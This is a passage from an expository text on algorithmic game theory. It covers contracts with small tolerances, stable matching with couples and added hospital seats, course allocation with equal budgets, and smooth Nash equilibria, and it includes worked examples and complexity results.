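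Lipton and colleagues' proof also relies on a random sample, but the sample comes from an equilibrium that the algorithm doesn't have, so the algorithm must try every possible sample. The seller's algorithm can draw from a known distribution. Its constraints are also linear in the one rule it has to choose, whereas Alice's incentive constraints multiply her unknown probabilities by Bob's. (Linear constraints are also the reason why a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends actions to the players, takes only polynomial time to compute.)

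### Contracts

An employer who cannot observe how hard a worker works can still pay according to the result. Suppose success is worth 100 to the employer, and effort costs the worker 10 but raises the probability of success from 0.4 to 0.9. A bonus b for success makes effort worthwhile if 0.9b − 10 ≥ 0.4b. The smallest such bonus is 20, which leaves the employer 72 on average. If the worker tolerates a loss of 1, a bonus of 18 is enough, and the employer keeps 73.8.

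With 50 tasks that can each succeed or fail, a contract may need 2⁵⁰ different payments. Paul Dütting, Tim Roughgarden and Inbal Talgam-Cohen showed in 2020 that slack helps if the worker has a fixed number of possible actions. For any δ > 0, their polynomial-time algorithm finds a contract under which the worker loses at most δ by taking the intended action instead of another, and the employer earns at least as much as under the best contract without slack.

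For each intended action, the cheapest contract is the solution of a linear program. Its dual has one variable for each alternative action and one constraint for each of the 2⁵⁰ outcomes. To find a violated constraint, the algorithm looks for the outcome that is least likely under the alternatives relative to the intended action. It rounds these relative likelihoods so that they fit in a table of manageable size, as Hochbaum and Shmoys did with item sizes in bin packing, and the slack allows for the rounding error. If the number of actions is unlimited, the table becomes too large. Even finding a contract within a constant factor of the best is then NP-hard, whether there is no slack or a sufficiently small amount.

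### When people act on a small incentive

All of these guarantees assume that people ignore a small gain, which they may not do. In the example with one task, a bonus of 18 earns the employer 1.8 more than she would get without slack, provided the worker makes an effort. But the worker gains 1 by making no effort, and the employer then earns 0.4 × 82 = 32.8, which is 41 less than if he had made one.

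Some evidence suggests that people pass up small gains. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, players defect in every round of any exact equilibrium, but Braverman and colleagues note that players in experiments use strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. If the two firms from the earlier example play 100 rounds this way, a firm can gain only by defecting in the last one. That adds 0.05, or an average of 0.0005 per round. Such behaviour supports a tolerance of that size, but hardly one of 0.1.

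An employer can repair a contract with slack, so she doesn't have to rely on tolerance. She adds a share s of her profit to the worker's pay. Under the old contract, the worker gains at most δ by switching to another action, so he now switches only if this lowers her profit before the share by at most δ/s. In the example, δ = 1 and a share of one tenth is enough, since shirking would lower the profit by 41, which is more than δ/s = 10. The worker makes the effort, and the employer keeps 66.4. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a share of √δ limits her total loss to about 2√δ for any contract, and she doesn't need to know which incentive constraints the old contract violated.

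A seller who knows the market only through samples cannot make this repair. To be certain that a buyer with no tolerance would follow the advice, the seller would have to know whether the one state in a hundred million exists.

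## Matching and course allocation with extra seats, from 2011

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so tolerating small losses can make equilibria easier to find but isn't needed for one to exist. Markets for indivisible places, such as hospital jobs or seats in university courses, may have no stable outcome, and adding a few places can create one. The benchmark is then stability at the original capacities, a requirement that may be impossible to meet, rather than an optimal value.

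### Couples who apply together

In a hospital match, doctors and hospitals rank each other, and each hospital has a fixed number of seats. A doctor and a hospital block a matching if she prefers the hospital to her current place and the hospital either has a free seat or prefers her to one of its doctors. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital block it.

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable matching always exists if everyone applies alone. In their algorithm, doctors apply to hospitals in order of preference, and each hospital provisionally keeps its best applicants so far and rejects the rest. A hospital replaces a doctor only with one it prefers, so it never ends up preferring a doctor it rejected to one it kept.

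Couples rank pairs of jobs, which can make a stable matching impossible. Nguyen and Vohra (2015), in *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings with Couples*, give a small example that they credit to Alvin Roth. Two hospitals, North and South, have one seat each. Ann and Ben are a couple who will accept only Ann at North and Ben at South. Carl applies alone and prefers North to South. North prefers Ann to Carl, and South prefers Carl to Ben.

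| Placement | Who blocks it |
|---|---|
| Ann at North, Ben at South | Carl and South, which prefers him to Ben |
| Carl at North | Ann and Ben, since North prefers Ann and South has a free seat |
| Carl at South | Carl and North, which has a free seat |
| Nobody | Carl and either hospital |

If North has a second seat, Ann and Carl can both work there while Ben works at South, and all three get their first choice. A second seat at South also works, because Carl then joins Ben there and North will not replace Ann with him. Even removing North's only seat restores stability, with Carl at South and the couple unemployed.

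Deciding whether a market with couples has a stable matching is NP-hard. In the US residency match, which places about 20,000 medical graduates, couples make up 5 to 10 per cent of participants. Nguyen and Vohra report that the algorithm used there had never failed to find a stable matching. Elsewhere the share of couples is as high as 40 per cent. *Stability in large matching markets with complementarities* shows that in large random markets a stable matching very probably exists if the number of couples grows more slowly than the market. If couples remain a fixed share, the probability that no stable matching exists stays above a positive constant, however large the market.

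### Buying courses with equal budgets

Eric Budish proved in 2011 that allowing a small error in the number of seats restores the existence of an equilibrium in another market, the allocation of university courses. He started from an older idea, competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Every student receives the same budget of artificial money, every course has a price, and each student takes her favourite schedule among those she can afford. The prices form an equilibrium if no course is overfull and only courses priced at zero have empty seats. Because budgets are equal, each student could have afforded anyone else's schedule, so she has no reason to envy another student.

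Such prices may not exist. If two students each have a budget of 1 and want the last seat in a course, both buy it at any price up to 1, and neither does at a higher price. Budgets of 1 and 1.01 solve this problem, since a price of 1.005 excludes only the student with the smaller budget.

Slightly unequal budgets do not always allow prices that clear the market. Suppose courses A, B and C have one seat each, and three students want only the pairs AB, BC and CA. Only one of them can have her pair, say AB. Course C then has an empty seat, so its price must be zero, and A and B must each cost more than 1 to keep the other two students from buying their pairs. The pair AB then costs more than 2, which nobody can afford. If B has a second seat, the market clears at prices of 0.6 for A and C and 0.3 for B. The first two students pay 0.9 each, and the third cannot afford her pair at 1.2.

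Budish therefore allowed budgets between 1 and 1 + β and a clearing error of at most α. The clearing error is

√(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_M²),

where M is the number of courses and z_j is the number of seats by which course j is overfull, or has empty seats despite a positive price. He proved that for any preferences and any β > 0, such an approximate equilibrium exists with

α = √(kM/2),

where k is the largest number of courses a student can take. In the example with three courses, the bound is √3, or about 1.7, and the second seat in B causes an error of 1.

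For 50 courses and 5 per student, the bound is √125, or about 11.2. A single course could be off by 11 seats, or half of the courses by two seats and the rest by one, for a total of 75. The bound does not depend on the number of students, so those 75 seats would be 1.5 per cent of the seats taken if 1,000 students take five courses each, and 15 per cent if 100 students do. Budish also showed that in some markets no prices achieve an error of smaller order than √(kM).

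### Prices that compute

Budish's proof uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no fast way to find the prices. Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* that finding them is PPAD-complete.

Their proof builds markets whose prices perform a computation. Suppose 400 students want courses X and Y together and nothing else, Y has 200 seats, and at most 100 other students want Y. If X and Y together cost more than any budget, none of the 400 buys Y, so it has at least 100 empty seats. If they cost less than 1, all 400 buy both, and Y is overfull by at least 200. Either error is far above 11.2, so the price of Y must be 1 minus the price of X, to within β. Other small groups of courses add, halve or compare prices. Combined, these groups form a circuit whose outputs feed back into its inputs, and finding consistent values for such a circuit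 is PPAD-hard.

Allowing a larger clearing error does not make the problem easier, because the same construction still works with more students. The original proof needed a very small β, but *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) notes that later results extend the hardness to some constant β. Beating Budish's bound is harder still, since Othman and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish markets with an exact equilibrium from markets in which every approximate equilibrium has an error of order √(kM).

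These markets are artificial, but a heuristic has done well on real ones. The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania has used it to assign MBA students to courses. It searches for good prices by raising the prices of overfull courses and lowering the prices of courses with empty seats. According to Othman and colleagues, the resulting error is often much smaller than Budish's bound, but on some inputs it exceeds the bound.

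### At most two seats per hospital

For couples, the final version of Nguyen and Vohra's paper, Nguyen and Vohra (2018), gives a guarantee for each hospital. For any preferences of doctors and couples, some change of capacities makes a stable matching possible such that

- no hospital gains or loses more than two seats
- the total number of seats does not fall, and rises by at most four.

*Near Feasible Stable Matchings with Complementarities* (Nguyen and Vohra, 2014) gave limits of 4 per hospital and 9 in total. The 2015 version improved the per-hospital limit to 3 and kept the total at 9. These limits do not depend on the size of the market. An additional resident costs about $100,000, so four seats are a minor expense in a national programme of over $10 billion. But two seats can matter a great deal to one hospital, since some residency programmes in internal medicine have only four.

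The proof first finds a stable matching in which doctors can be divided between hospitals, then rounds it to a matching of whole doctors.

### A stable matching in fractions

A fractional matching gives each doctor or couple shares of several placements that sum to at most 1, and no hospital's shares add up to more than its capacity. Nguyen and Vohra extend stability to fractional matchings by requiring that, for every possible placement, either the applicant or a hospital involved is fully occupied and likes everything they already hold at least as much as that placement.

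Scarf's lemma, which Herbert Scarf proved in 1967, guarantees that such a fractional matching always exists. In the example, it gives half a placement to the couple, half of Carl to North and half of him to South:

- South rejects a larger share for the couple, because it is full and prefers Carl to Ben.
- North rejects a larger share of Carl, because it is full and prefers Ann.
- Carl rejects a larger share at South, because he is fully employed and prefers North.

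This is the only fractional matching in this market of the kind Scarf's lemma provides, so no integral matching meets the requirement.

### Rounding without losing stability

Two rules preserve stability during the rounding. Nobody receives a placement in which their share was zero, and anyone who was fully placed remains fully placed. If an applicant had a reason to reject some placement, she still has it, because her final job is one of those she held a share of. A hospital with such a reason also keeps it, provided that its new capacity equals the number of doctors it ends up with. It is then still full, and all its doctors are ones it already held in part. (For hospitals with free seats, the proof adds dummy doctors, whom every hospital ranks last, and removes them at the end.)

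The rounding repeatedly solves a linear program that fills as many seats as possible under the remaining capacity limits, fixes every share that has become 0 or 1, and then drops one limit. Nguyen and Vohra explain in an online appendix that the rounding may drop a hospital's limit once accepting all its fractional placements in full would take at most three seats. At that point these placements occupy a whole number of seats strictly between 0 and 3, so one or two. After rounding they occupy between 0 and 3, so the hospital's total changes by at most two.

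A counting argument explains why there is always a limit to drop. At a corner of the set of solutions, the number of fractional placements equals the number of independent limits that involve them and hold with equality. Suppose we split one token for each fractional placement among the limits that involve it. For a couple's placement, a quarter of the token goes to a hospital for each seat used there, and the remaining half goes to the couple's own limit of 1. For a single doctor's placement, a quarter goes to the hospital and three quarters go to the doctor's limit.

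If every remaining hospital needed four or more seats for its fractional placements, each would receive at least one token. So would every fully placed applicant with a fractional placement, because such an applicant has at least two. The limits could then be as numerous as the placements only if every token were used up exactly. Nguyen and Vohra show that in this case the limits are not independent, which is a contradiction. (The limit on the total number of seats needs a separate argument.)

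In the example, the algorithm can first drop North's limit. The linear program then places Carl entirely at North and leaves the couple at one half, because the total may not exceed two seats. Once the algorithm also drops the limit on the total, the couple receives its full placement. North ends up with two doctors, one more than its capacity. Starting with South's limit would have given South the extra doctor instead, so an organiser can favour the hospital that is easier to expand. A modified version does not change the capacity of any hospital to which no couple applies, which protects small rural hospitals.

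### Tighter bounds and easier cases

Wu, Xu and Biró (2026), in *Capacity Modification for Matching with Couples*, reduced the increase in total seats from four to one for markets in which each couple accepts either two jobs or none. This is the best possible bound, because they describe a market with three hospitals, four couples and two single doctors that has no stable matching unless the total rises, even if each hospital can gain or lose two seats. It is still unknown whether a change of one seat per hospital is always enough.

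One seat per hospital is enough if couples' preferences resemble those of two individuals. Each partner must have a personal ranking of hospitals, and when two options differ only in one partner's job, the couple must prefer the option that this partner ranks higher. The couple must also accept any combination of hospitals that are acceptable to each partner individually. Under these conditions, *Couples can be tractable* (2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that changes each capacity by at most one. Wu and colleagues improved the analysis so that hospitals only gain seats, at most one each and no more in total than the number of couples. The running time is proportional to the length of the input. But many couples apply together because they want to live in the same city, so they would reject some of the combinations that the second condition requires them to accept.

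The rounding method also works for larger groups. In *Near-Feasible Solutions to Complex Stable Matching Problems*, Csáji (2025) considers markets in which each placement needs the agreement of up to ℓ participants, and proves that changing each capacity by at most ℓ − 1 is enough to guarantee a stable solution. A couple counts as one participant, so a couple and two hospitals form a group of three, which gives the same limit of two seats. The method also covers colleges that share a common quota and networks that carry several kinds of goods. For ℓ = 2, where any two participants can form a pair, the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

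### Stability at the wrong capacity

The new matching is stable only for the new capacities. In the example, North wanted one doctor but has two, and it would rather dismiss Carl unless someone pays for the second seat. A hospital that loses a seat has an incentive to hire someone outside the match.

*Near-Feasible Stable Matchings* (Glitzner, 2026) measures such incentives at the original capacities. Its model has no couples, but any two participants can form a pair. Suppose three academics each want one co-author. Ada prefers Bo to Cy, Bo prefers Cy to Ada, and Cy prefers Ada to Bo. Whichever two work together, one of them would rather work with the third, who is alone and would agree. If Ada works with both Bo and Cy, the outcome is stable for her new capacity of two. But Ada still wants only one co-author, so she would prefer to drop Cy. Bo would then leave her for Cy, and the cycle would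 start again.

Glitzner proved that the smallest possible changes in capacity and the weakest possible incentives to deviate can be achieved together. A polynomial-time algorithm does this both for individual participants and in total. If capacities may only fall, minimizing the incentives is NP-hard. These results do not cover couples, for whom even finding a stable matching with changed capacities is hard.

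### Hardness for every fixed allowance

Nguyen and Vohra's method depends on the fractional matching from Scarf's lemma, which is PPAD-complete to compute. This left open whether another method could find the final matching quickly without the fractional one. In *Finding Integral Stable Matchings is PPAD-Complete* (November 2026), Csáji showed that no polynomial-time method exists unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. For every fixed whole number r ≥ 1, it is PPAD-hard to find new capacities, each within r seats of the original, and a matching that is stable for them. The problem remains hard when each couple accepts only two pairs of jobs. It is also hard with Nguyen and Vohra's exact limits of two seats per hospital and four in total.

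The proof starts from Pure-Circuit, a problem about circuits with two kinds of gate. Each node of the circuit has the value 0, 1 or "undetermined". A NOR gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if at least one input is 1. A purifying gate copies an input of 0 or 1 to its two outputs, and if its input is undetermined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. The circuit can contain loops, so evaluating the gates one after another may not work. Values that satisfy every gate always exist, but finding them is PPAD-complete.

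Csáji turns the circuit into an admissions market in which a student needs a place both in a programme and at the university that offers it. Such a student corresponds to a couple, with one partner applying to the university and the other to the programme. Three students represent the value at each point of the circuit. Each student's first choice, called her home, is a programme in the gate that produces the value, and her second choice is a programme in the gate that takes it as input. The value is 0 if all three are at home, 1 if all three are away, and otherwise undetermined. Students who lose their places at home take seats in the next gate, which carries the value forward.

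In a NOR gate, the arriving students compete with seven local students for nine seats at one university. Three reserve students hope to take the places of three of the local students.

- If nobody arrives, the local students keep their programmes. The reserve students go to a second university with three seats, where they have priority over the three output students. All three output students are then away from home, so the output is 1.
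- If three or more students arrive, the first university becomes too full for some of the local students. The reserve students outrank them there and take over their programmes. The second university stays free for the output students, so the output is 0.

In a purifying gate, the university has seven seats, and priorities determine the order in which the output students lose their places. If at most one of the three possible arrivals occurs, the second output is 0, and if two or more occur, the first output is 1, so at least one output is always determined.

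So far, a single extra seat could change a value. To prevent this, Csáji replaces every student with 24r copies and enlarges the programmes and universities accordingly. For r = 2, each point of the circuit has 144 students. Its value is 0 if at most 8 of them are away from home and 1 if at least 136 are. The first university in a NOR gate now has 432 seats and must distinguish between at most 16 arrivals and at least 130. Adding or removing two seats at every university and programme does not close this gap, so every permitted solution still gives consistent values for the circuit.

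### Existence without a fast algorithm

All the markets in this proof have a stable matching at their original capacities, so the difficulty is in finding one, not in deciding how many seats to add. Being allowed to add seats does not make this easier. The proof that a matching exists does not provide a fast way to find one either, because it only guarantees that a path ends somewhere, as in the directed graph that defines PPAD.

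Slack absorbs rounding errors in matching, as it did in bin packing, but the hard step in matching is finding the fractional solution to round. The slack in bin packing was also a fixed share of each bin, whereas a fixed number of seats becomes insignificant as hospitals grow. Csáji's result still covers small percentage changes. No capacity in his construction exceeds 216r, so the problem remains hard if every capacity can change by up to 1/216, or about 0.46 per cent. The theorem does not settle whether a larger change, such as 10 per cent, would make it easy.

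The hard markets also require couples who each accept two specific pairs of jobs but no mixture of them. These preferences violate the second condition behind the fast algorithm for one seat per hospital. Capacities matter too, because if every university and programme in Csáji's admissions market has only one seat, an algorithm finds a stable assignment in linear time.

Ordinary markets seem to be much easier. Wu and colleagues used integer programming to find the smallest number of added seats in simulated markets of 100 to 30,000 doctors, and solved 95.4 per cent of the cases within ten minutes each on a laptop. In a separate test of 96,000 markets with 100 or 500 doctors, 12,830 had no stable matching. Adding one seat produced a stable matching in 96.4 per cent of these, and none needed more than three.

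Extra seats can create or destroy stability, depending on where they are added. The researchers tested 12,000 markets of 100 doctors, each with 90 seats and then with 95, without reducing any hospital's capacity. The five extra seats created a stable matching in 1,587 markets that had none before, but destroyed stability in 2,166 others.

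## Nash equilibria tested only against spread-out deviations, from 2023

Adding seats can ensure that a stable matching exists, but finding one may still be hard. For Nash equilibria, tolerating small losses makes it possible to find one in quasi-polynomial time, and Rubinstein's lower bound suggests that this tolerance alone can't make the search any faster. In 2023, Daskalakis and colleagues reached polynomial time by tolerating small losses and testing each player's strategy only against spread-out deviations.

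### Weak and strong smooth equilibria

Suppose each player has n actions and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For a number σ between 1/n and 1, a mixed strategy is σ-smooth if it puts probability at most 1/(σn) on any one action, so it has to use at least σn actions. Daskalakis and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium:

- In a weak σ-smooth Nash equilibrium, players may use any strategies, and no player can gain by switching to a σ-smooth strategy.
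- In a strong σ-smooth Nash equilibrium, the players' own strategies must also be σ-smooth.

In the ε-approximate versions, a player may gain up to ε by such a switch.

For n = 100 and σ = 0.1, a smooth strategy plays each action with probability at most 1/10. The best smooth deviation puts 1/10 on each of the player's ten best actions, so it earns their average payoff. If those ten actions are each worth 1, the cap doesn't reduce what she can earn by deviating. If one action is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the best smooth deviation earns only 0.1. A player who already earns 0.1 then meets the condition, although she could earn 1 by always playing the good action.

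When σ = 1/n, the cap has no effect, and both definitions reduce to the ordinary Nash equilibrium. When σ = 1, the only smooth strategy is the uniform one, so in every game it is an equilibrium for all players to choose uniformly at random.

Both kinds of equilibrium always exist. Every Nash equilibrium is also a weak smooth equilibrium, because if no deviation helps a player, no smooth deviation does either. Strong equilibria exist by J. B. Rosen's 1965 theorem for games with convex strategy sets.

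The weak form has the structure of resource augmentation. The resource is the freedom to concentrate probability on a few actions, which is unlimited for the players and limited for the comparator. The strong form limits both, so it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game with fewer strategies. This restriction can lower payoffs. Suppose Alice and Bob each name a number from 1 to 100 and both earn 1 if the numbers match. Always naming 7 is a Nash equilibrium, and therefore a weak smooth one. In a strong equilibrium with σ = 0.1, neither can name any number more than a tenth of the time, so they earn at most 0.1 each on average.

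### Noise in the game or in the strategies

Daskalakis and colleagues started from smoothed analysis rather than resource augmentation. Smoothed analysis adds random noise to a worst-case input to see whether the problem becomes easier. In a game, the obvious place to add noise is the payoff table. Several experts had conjectured that this would make Nash equilibria easy to find, which could have explained how real players reach them. *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (2020) showed that the problem remains PPAD-complete, under randomised reductions, even when the noise is of constant size. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (2025) gives a deterministic algorithm for approximate equilibria in games with random payoffs.

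Smooth equilibria allow a worst-case payoff table and apply smoothness to the strategies instead. A smooth distribution never puts much probability on any single value.

### Why the number of actions drops out

The lists that Lipton and colleagues drew from an equilibrium had to grow with log n so that no single action would be overrated. A smooth deviation cannot exploit a single overrated action, because it earns an average over at least σn actions. Only the average error of the most overrated actions matters.

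If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest of 1,000 would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations, and the largest of a million about 4.9. The average of the largest tenth would be about 1.75 standard deviations in both cases.

The proof does not need independent errors. Let U_i be the error for action i against a list of k draws, and let w be any σ-smooth strategy. Because the exponential function is convex, every λ > 0 satisfies

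e^(λ Σ w_i U_i) ≤ Σ w_i e^(λU_i) ≤ (1/(σn)) Σ e^(λU_i).

The last sum has n terms, each with an expected value of at most e^(λ²/(8k)), so the n cancels and leaves e^(λ²/(8k))/σ. The argument for single actions has a factor of n in place of 1/σ. With the best choice of λ, there is a probability of at most e^(−kε²/2)/σ that some smooth deviation looks more than ε/2 better than it is, so k has to grow only like log(1/σ)/ε².

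For two players with ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, lists of 700 actions are enough, no matter how large the game is. Ordinary approximate equilibria took 1,659 draws for 1,000 actions and would take about 4,400 for a billion.

### Trying every pair of lists

The first algorithm tries every pair of lists of length k. To test a pair, it computes the payoff of each of Alice's actions against Bob's list, averages the σn highest payoffs, and compares that average with what Alice earns from her own list. It then does the same for Bob. For two players this takes n^(O(log(1/σ)/ε²)) steps, which is polynomial in n when σ and ε are fixed. When σ = 1/n, this matches the quasi-polynomial running time of Lipton and colleagues' algorithm.

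The search can also find a pair of strategies whose total payoff is within ε of the best exact Nash equilibrium's. That equilibrium is also a weak smooth equilibrium, so the sampling argument yields a pair of lists with almost the same payoffs. The algorithm then keeps the passing pair with the highest total payoff. If the planted clique conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve this guarantee with ordinary ε-approximate equilibria for small ε.

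None of this is practical. Lists of 700 actions for each of two players mean an exponent of about 1,400.

### Looking at a small part of the game

A randomised algorithm can find a weak approximate equilibrium in time that does not depend on n. The algorithm works because a smooth strategy is never very different from choosing at random.

Suppose Alice's strategy x in some strong equilibrium plays action i with probability x_i. One can draw from x by picking an action uniformly at random, keeping it with probability σn · x_i, and otherwise picking again. The cap ensures that σn · x_i is at most 1. For σ = 0.1, one pick in ten is kept on average, and the chance that 100 picks in a row are all rejected is below 1 in 30,000. The algorithm cannot do this because it does not have x. But the procedure shows that a large enough random set of actions very probably contains a suitable list, so the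 algorithm needs to try only the lists within that set.

Testing a pair of lists would normally require the payoffs of all n actions, but the algorithm instead takes a second random sample and averages the best σ-fraction of it. The sample will often miss the best action, but in a game with a million actions and σ = 0.1, that action can add at most 1/100,000 to the value of a smooth deviation. For a fixed number of players, the number of payoffs the algorithm looks up is polynomial in 1/ε and 1/σ. Finding an ordinary ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game can require nearly all n² entries of the payoff table.

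Here, too, "constant time" means only that the running time does not grow with the size of the game. If the algorithm looks for lists of 700 actions in random sets of 70,000, it has more than 10^3,400 pairs of lists to try.

The randomness is essential. Suppose a game has one player and σ = 1/4, and a deterministic algorithm looks at half of the actions and finds that they all pay 0. Its answer is then fixed, so an adversary can choose, from the other half, a quarter of all actions that together get at most half of the answer's probability. If those actions pay 1 and all others pay 0, the answer earns at most 1/2, while the best smooth deviation earns 1.

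Even a randomised algorithm cannot find a strong equilibrium this quickly. With σ = 1/4, a smooth strategy must use at least a quarter of the actions. Suppose a coin toss sets each action's payoff to 0 or 1, and the algorithm reads the payoffs of only an eighth of the actions. At least half of the probability in its answer then falls on actions whose payoffs it has not read, and these average 1/2. The best smooth deviation almost certainly has a payoff of 1, because about half of all actions do. Daskalakis and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could quickly draw a single action from a strong equilibrium without writing out the whole strategy.

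### Spreading the strategies out again

The short lists are far from smooth in a large game. To obtain a strong equilibrium, the algorithm looks for smooth strategies that do the same job as the lists. For two players, it first finds a pair of lists that passes the weak test with tolerance ε/4. It then solves a linear program for smooth strategies x and y, with four requirements, each to within ε/4:

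- x earns Alice as much against Bob's list as her own list does.
- Every smooth strategy of Alice's earns her as much against y as against Bob's list.
- y earns Bob as much against Alice's list as his own list does.
- Every smooth strategy of Bob's earns him as much against x as against Alice's list.

These conditions are linear because the unknown strategies x and y are never multiplied by each other, only by the fixed lists or a fixed smooth strategy. The second and fourth conditions cover infinitely many strategies, but the algorithm can check them by sorting the actions by the size of the discrepancy and averaging the largest σn discrepancies.

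Any solution is a strong ε-approximate equilibrium. Replacing Bob's list by y changes the value of Alice's best smooth deviation by at most ε/4. Replacing both lists changes her payoff by at most 2ε/4, since x is a smooth strategy and the second condition applies to it. The weak test already allows a gain of ε/4, so her total gain is at most ε. A solution exists for at least one pair of lists, because an exact strong equilibrium satisfies the program for suitable lists drawn from it.

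With three or more players, Alice's payoff depends on a product of several unknown strategies, so the conditions are no longer linear. The algorithm then replaces the lists one player at a time, solving a separate linear program for each. The exponent of the running time grows like the fourth power of the number of players, compared with the square for the weak form. Some growth is unavoidable, because if each of m players has two actions, a cap with σ = 1/2 has no effect, and finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of such a game can take a number of look-ups exponential in m.

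### How small σ and ε can be

The fast algorithms need both σ and ε to stay fixed as the game grows. If either shrinks as an inverse power of n, the problem becomes as hard as computing an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

| σ | ε | Finding a weak equilibrium with two players |
|---|---|---|
| fixed | fixed | polynomial time, or constant time with randomness |
| shrinks like n^(−c) | fixed | no polynomial-time algorithm under Rubinstein's hypothesis for PPAD |
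| fixed | shrinks like n^(−c) | PPAD-hard |

The proof for small σ works by copying actions. Suppose a game has 100 actions per player and we replace each action with 100 identical copies, so that each player has N = 10,000 actions. Instead of always playing one original action, a player can play each of its copies with probability 1/100. This strategy is σ-smooth for σ = 1/100, or 1/√N. Smooth deviations in the large game are therefore as powerful as arbitrary deviations in the small one. Adding up the probabilities of the copies turns a smooth equilibrium of the large game into an ordinary equilibrium of the small game, with the same ε. More copies give the same result for σ equal to any small power of 1/N.

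Copying does not work for a fixed σ, since the small game could then have only 1/σ actions. The proof for small ε instead uses a game that gives the players a reason to spread their choices over many actions. Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 actions each, grouped into 50 pairs. Whenever they choose from the same pair, Bob pays Alice a very large stake. Every combination of actions also has small payoffs between 0 and 1, which encode a hard problem. If Bob favoured some pairs, Alice could gain by a smooth deviation towards them, and if Alice neglected some pairs, Bob could gain by a smooth deviation towards those. In an approximate smooth equilibrium, each player therefore chooses every pair with probability near 1/50, and at most 2/50.

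Now suppose Alice could gain an amount g by always playing some action a. She could instead keep her strategy with probability 49/50 and play a with probability 1/50. No action then has a probability above 3/50 = 0.06, the cap for σ = 1/6, so this deviation is smooth, and it gains her g/50. Therefore, if no smooth deviation gains more than ε, no deviation gains more than 50ε. For sufficiently small ε, the players' strategies are then an accurate approximation to a Nash equilibrium, and finding one is PPAD-hard even in games of this form.

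In zero-sum games, Nash equilibria are already easy to compute, so smoothness only saves time. Simple learning rules need a number of rounds proportional to log(1/σ) instead of log n. With n = 1,000,000 actions and σ = 0.1, they need about a sixth as many rounds.

### What counts as one action

The cap depends on the number of actions listed for a game, so describing the same game differently can change the cap. For instance, the earlier example with σ = 0.1 could be described with some of its actions listed ten times each.

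| Description of the game | Actions n | Value of the best smooth deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One good action, 99 worthless ones | 100 | 0.10 |
| The good action listed ten times | 109 | 0.92 |
| Each worthless action listed ten times | 991 | 0.01 |

A player has the same real options in every row. Duplicates do not change an ordinary Nash equilibrium, except in how a player divides probability among them.

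Daskalakis and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, their results still hold if another base distribution replaces the uniform one. Each action's probability may then be at most 1/σ times its base probability. If duplicates share the base probability of the original action, the value is 0.10 in all three rows. But someone has to choose the base distribution, and the choice matters a great deal. If the good action has a base probability of 0.1, a smooth deviation can always play it and earn 1. One natural candidate is the way people usually play. Some game-playing programs already keep their strategies close to human play, and Daskalakis and colleagues suggest that a version of smooth equilibrium could serve the same purpose.

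### Rare good actions

In the number-naming game, suppose Alice always names 7, while Bob names 7 a tenth of the time and 8 otherwise, so they match with probability 0.1. Alice could raise her payoff to 0.9 by naming 8, and Bob could raise his to 1 by always naming 7. Yet this is an exact weak equilibrium for σ = 0.1, because a deviation spread over ten numbers earns at most 0.1. *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) calls the smooth equilibrium "a more permissive solution concept". The weak equilibria include every Nash equilibrium, so the best of them is at least as good as the best Nash equilibrium, but the worst can be much worse.

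The two kinds of slack also add up. When σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, a player with one good action among 100 passes the test even if she never uses it, because the best smooth deviation would gain her only 0.1.

The cap lowers the payoff of the best deviation only slightly when good actions have neighbours that are nearly as good. Suppose a shop can set any of 1,000 prices in steps of one penny, and each penny away from the best price lowers its payoff by 0.001. For σ = 0.01, the best smooth deviation picks evenly among the ten best prices and loses 0.0025 on average. The cap lowers the payoff far more for a combination lock, where only one code works.

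Spread-out deviations are also the right comparator when no single action is important by itself. In machine learning, for example, boosting combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. It can be described as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses classifiers and the other chooses which training examples to emphasise. If the designer accepts errors on 1 per cent of the examples, the second player needs to compete only with weightings spread over at least 1 per cent of them. The number of boosting rounds then doesn't depend on the number of examples.

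### Noisy players

Daskalakis and colleagues defend the cap with evidence from economics that people do not reliably choose their best action. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, each player chooses as if her estimate of each action's payoff contained random noise. In the most common version, the logit rule, the probability that she plays an action with payoff u is proportional to e^(λu). The larger λ is, the more precisely she chooses.

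Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the logit rule makes no action more than e^λ times as likely as another. No action therefore has probability above e^λ/n, so the logit response is a σ-smooth strategy for σ = e^(−λ). The best smooth deviation then earns at least as much as a logit player would against the same opponents. For σ = 0.1, this holds for every λ up to about 2.3. If one of 100 actions has payoff 1 and the rest have payoff 0, a logit player with λ = 2.3 earns about 0.092, and the best smooth deviation earns 0.1.

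A player with λ = 2.3 is quite erratic, however, choosing an action worth 1 only ten times as often as one worth nothing. With λ = 10, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, and σ must fall to 1/22,000. The lists in the sampling argument become only about three times as long, because their length depends on log(1/σ), which equals λ. But the cap has no effect unless a game has more than 22,000 actions, so in smaller games the defence no longer justifies any departure from the Nash equilibrium.

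The argument also compares payoffs and does not show that noisy players reach a smooth equilibrium. For every distribution of the noise, Daskalakis and colleagues construct a one-player game in which the quantal response differs from every strong smooth equilibrium. If the noise is small, the player puts more probability on a single good action than the cap allows, and if it is large, she sometimes plays bad actions that a strong equilibrium never uses.

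Logit choice has the same problem with duplicate actions as the uniform cap. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* gives the example of a train worth 1 and several identical buses worth 0.9 each. For λ = 1, a logit traveller takes the train 52 per cent of the time if there is one bus, but only 1.1 per cent if there are 100. More general noise can avoid this, but quantal response with unrestricted noise is consistent with almost any behaviour in any game, so it does not justify any particular cap.

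### Players who fear or hope for surprises

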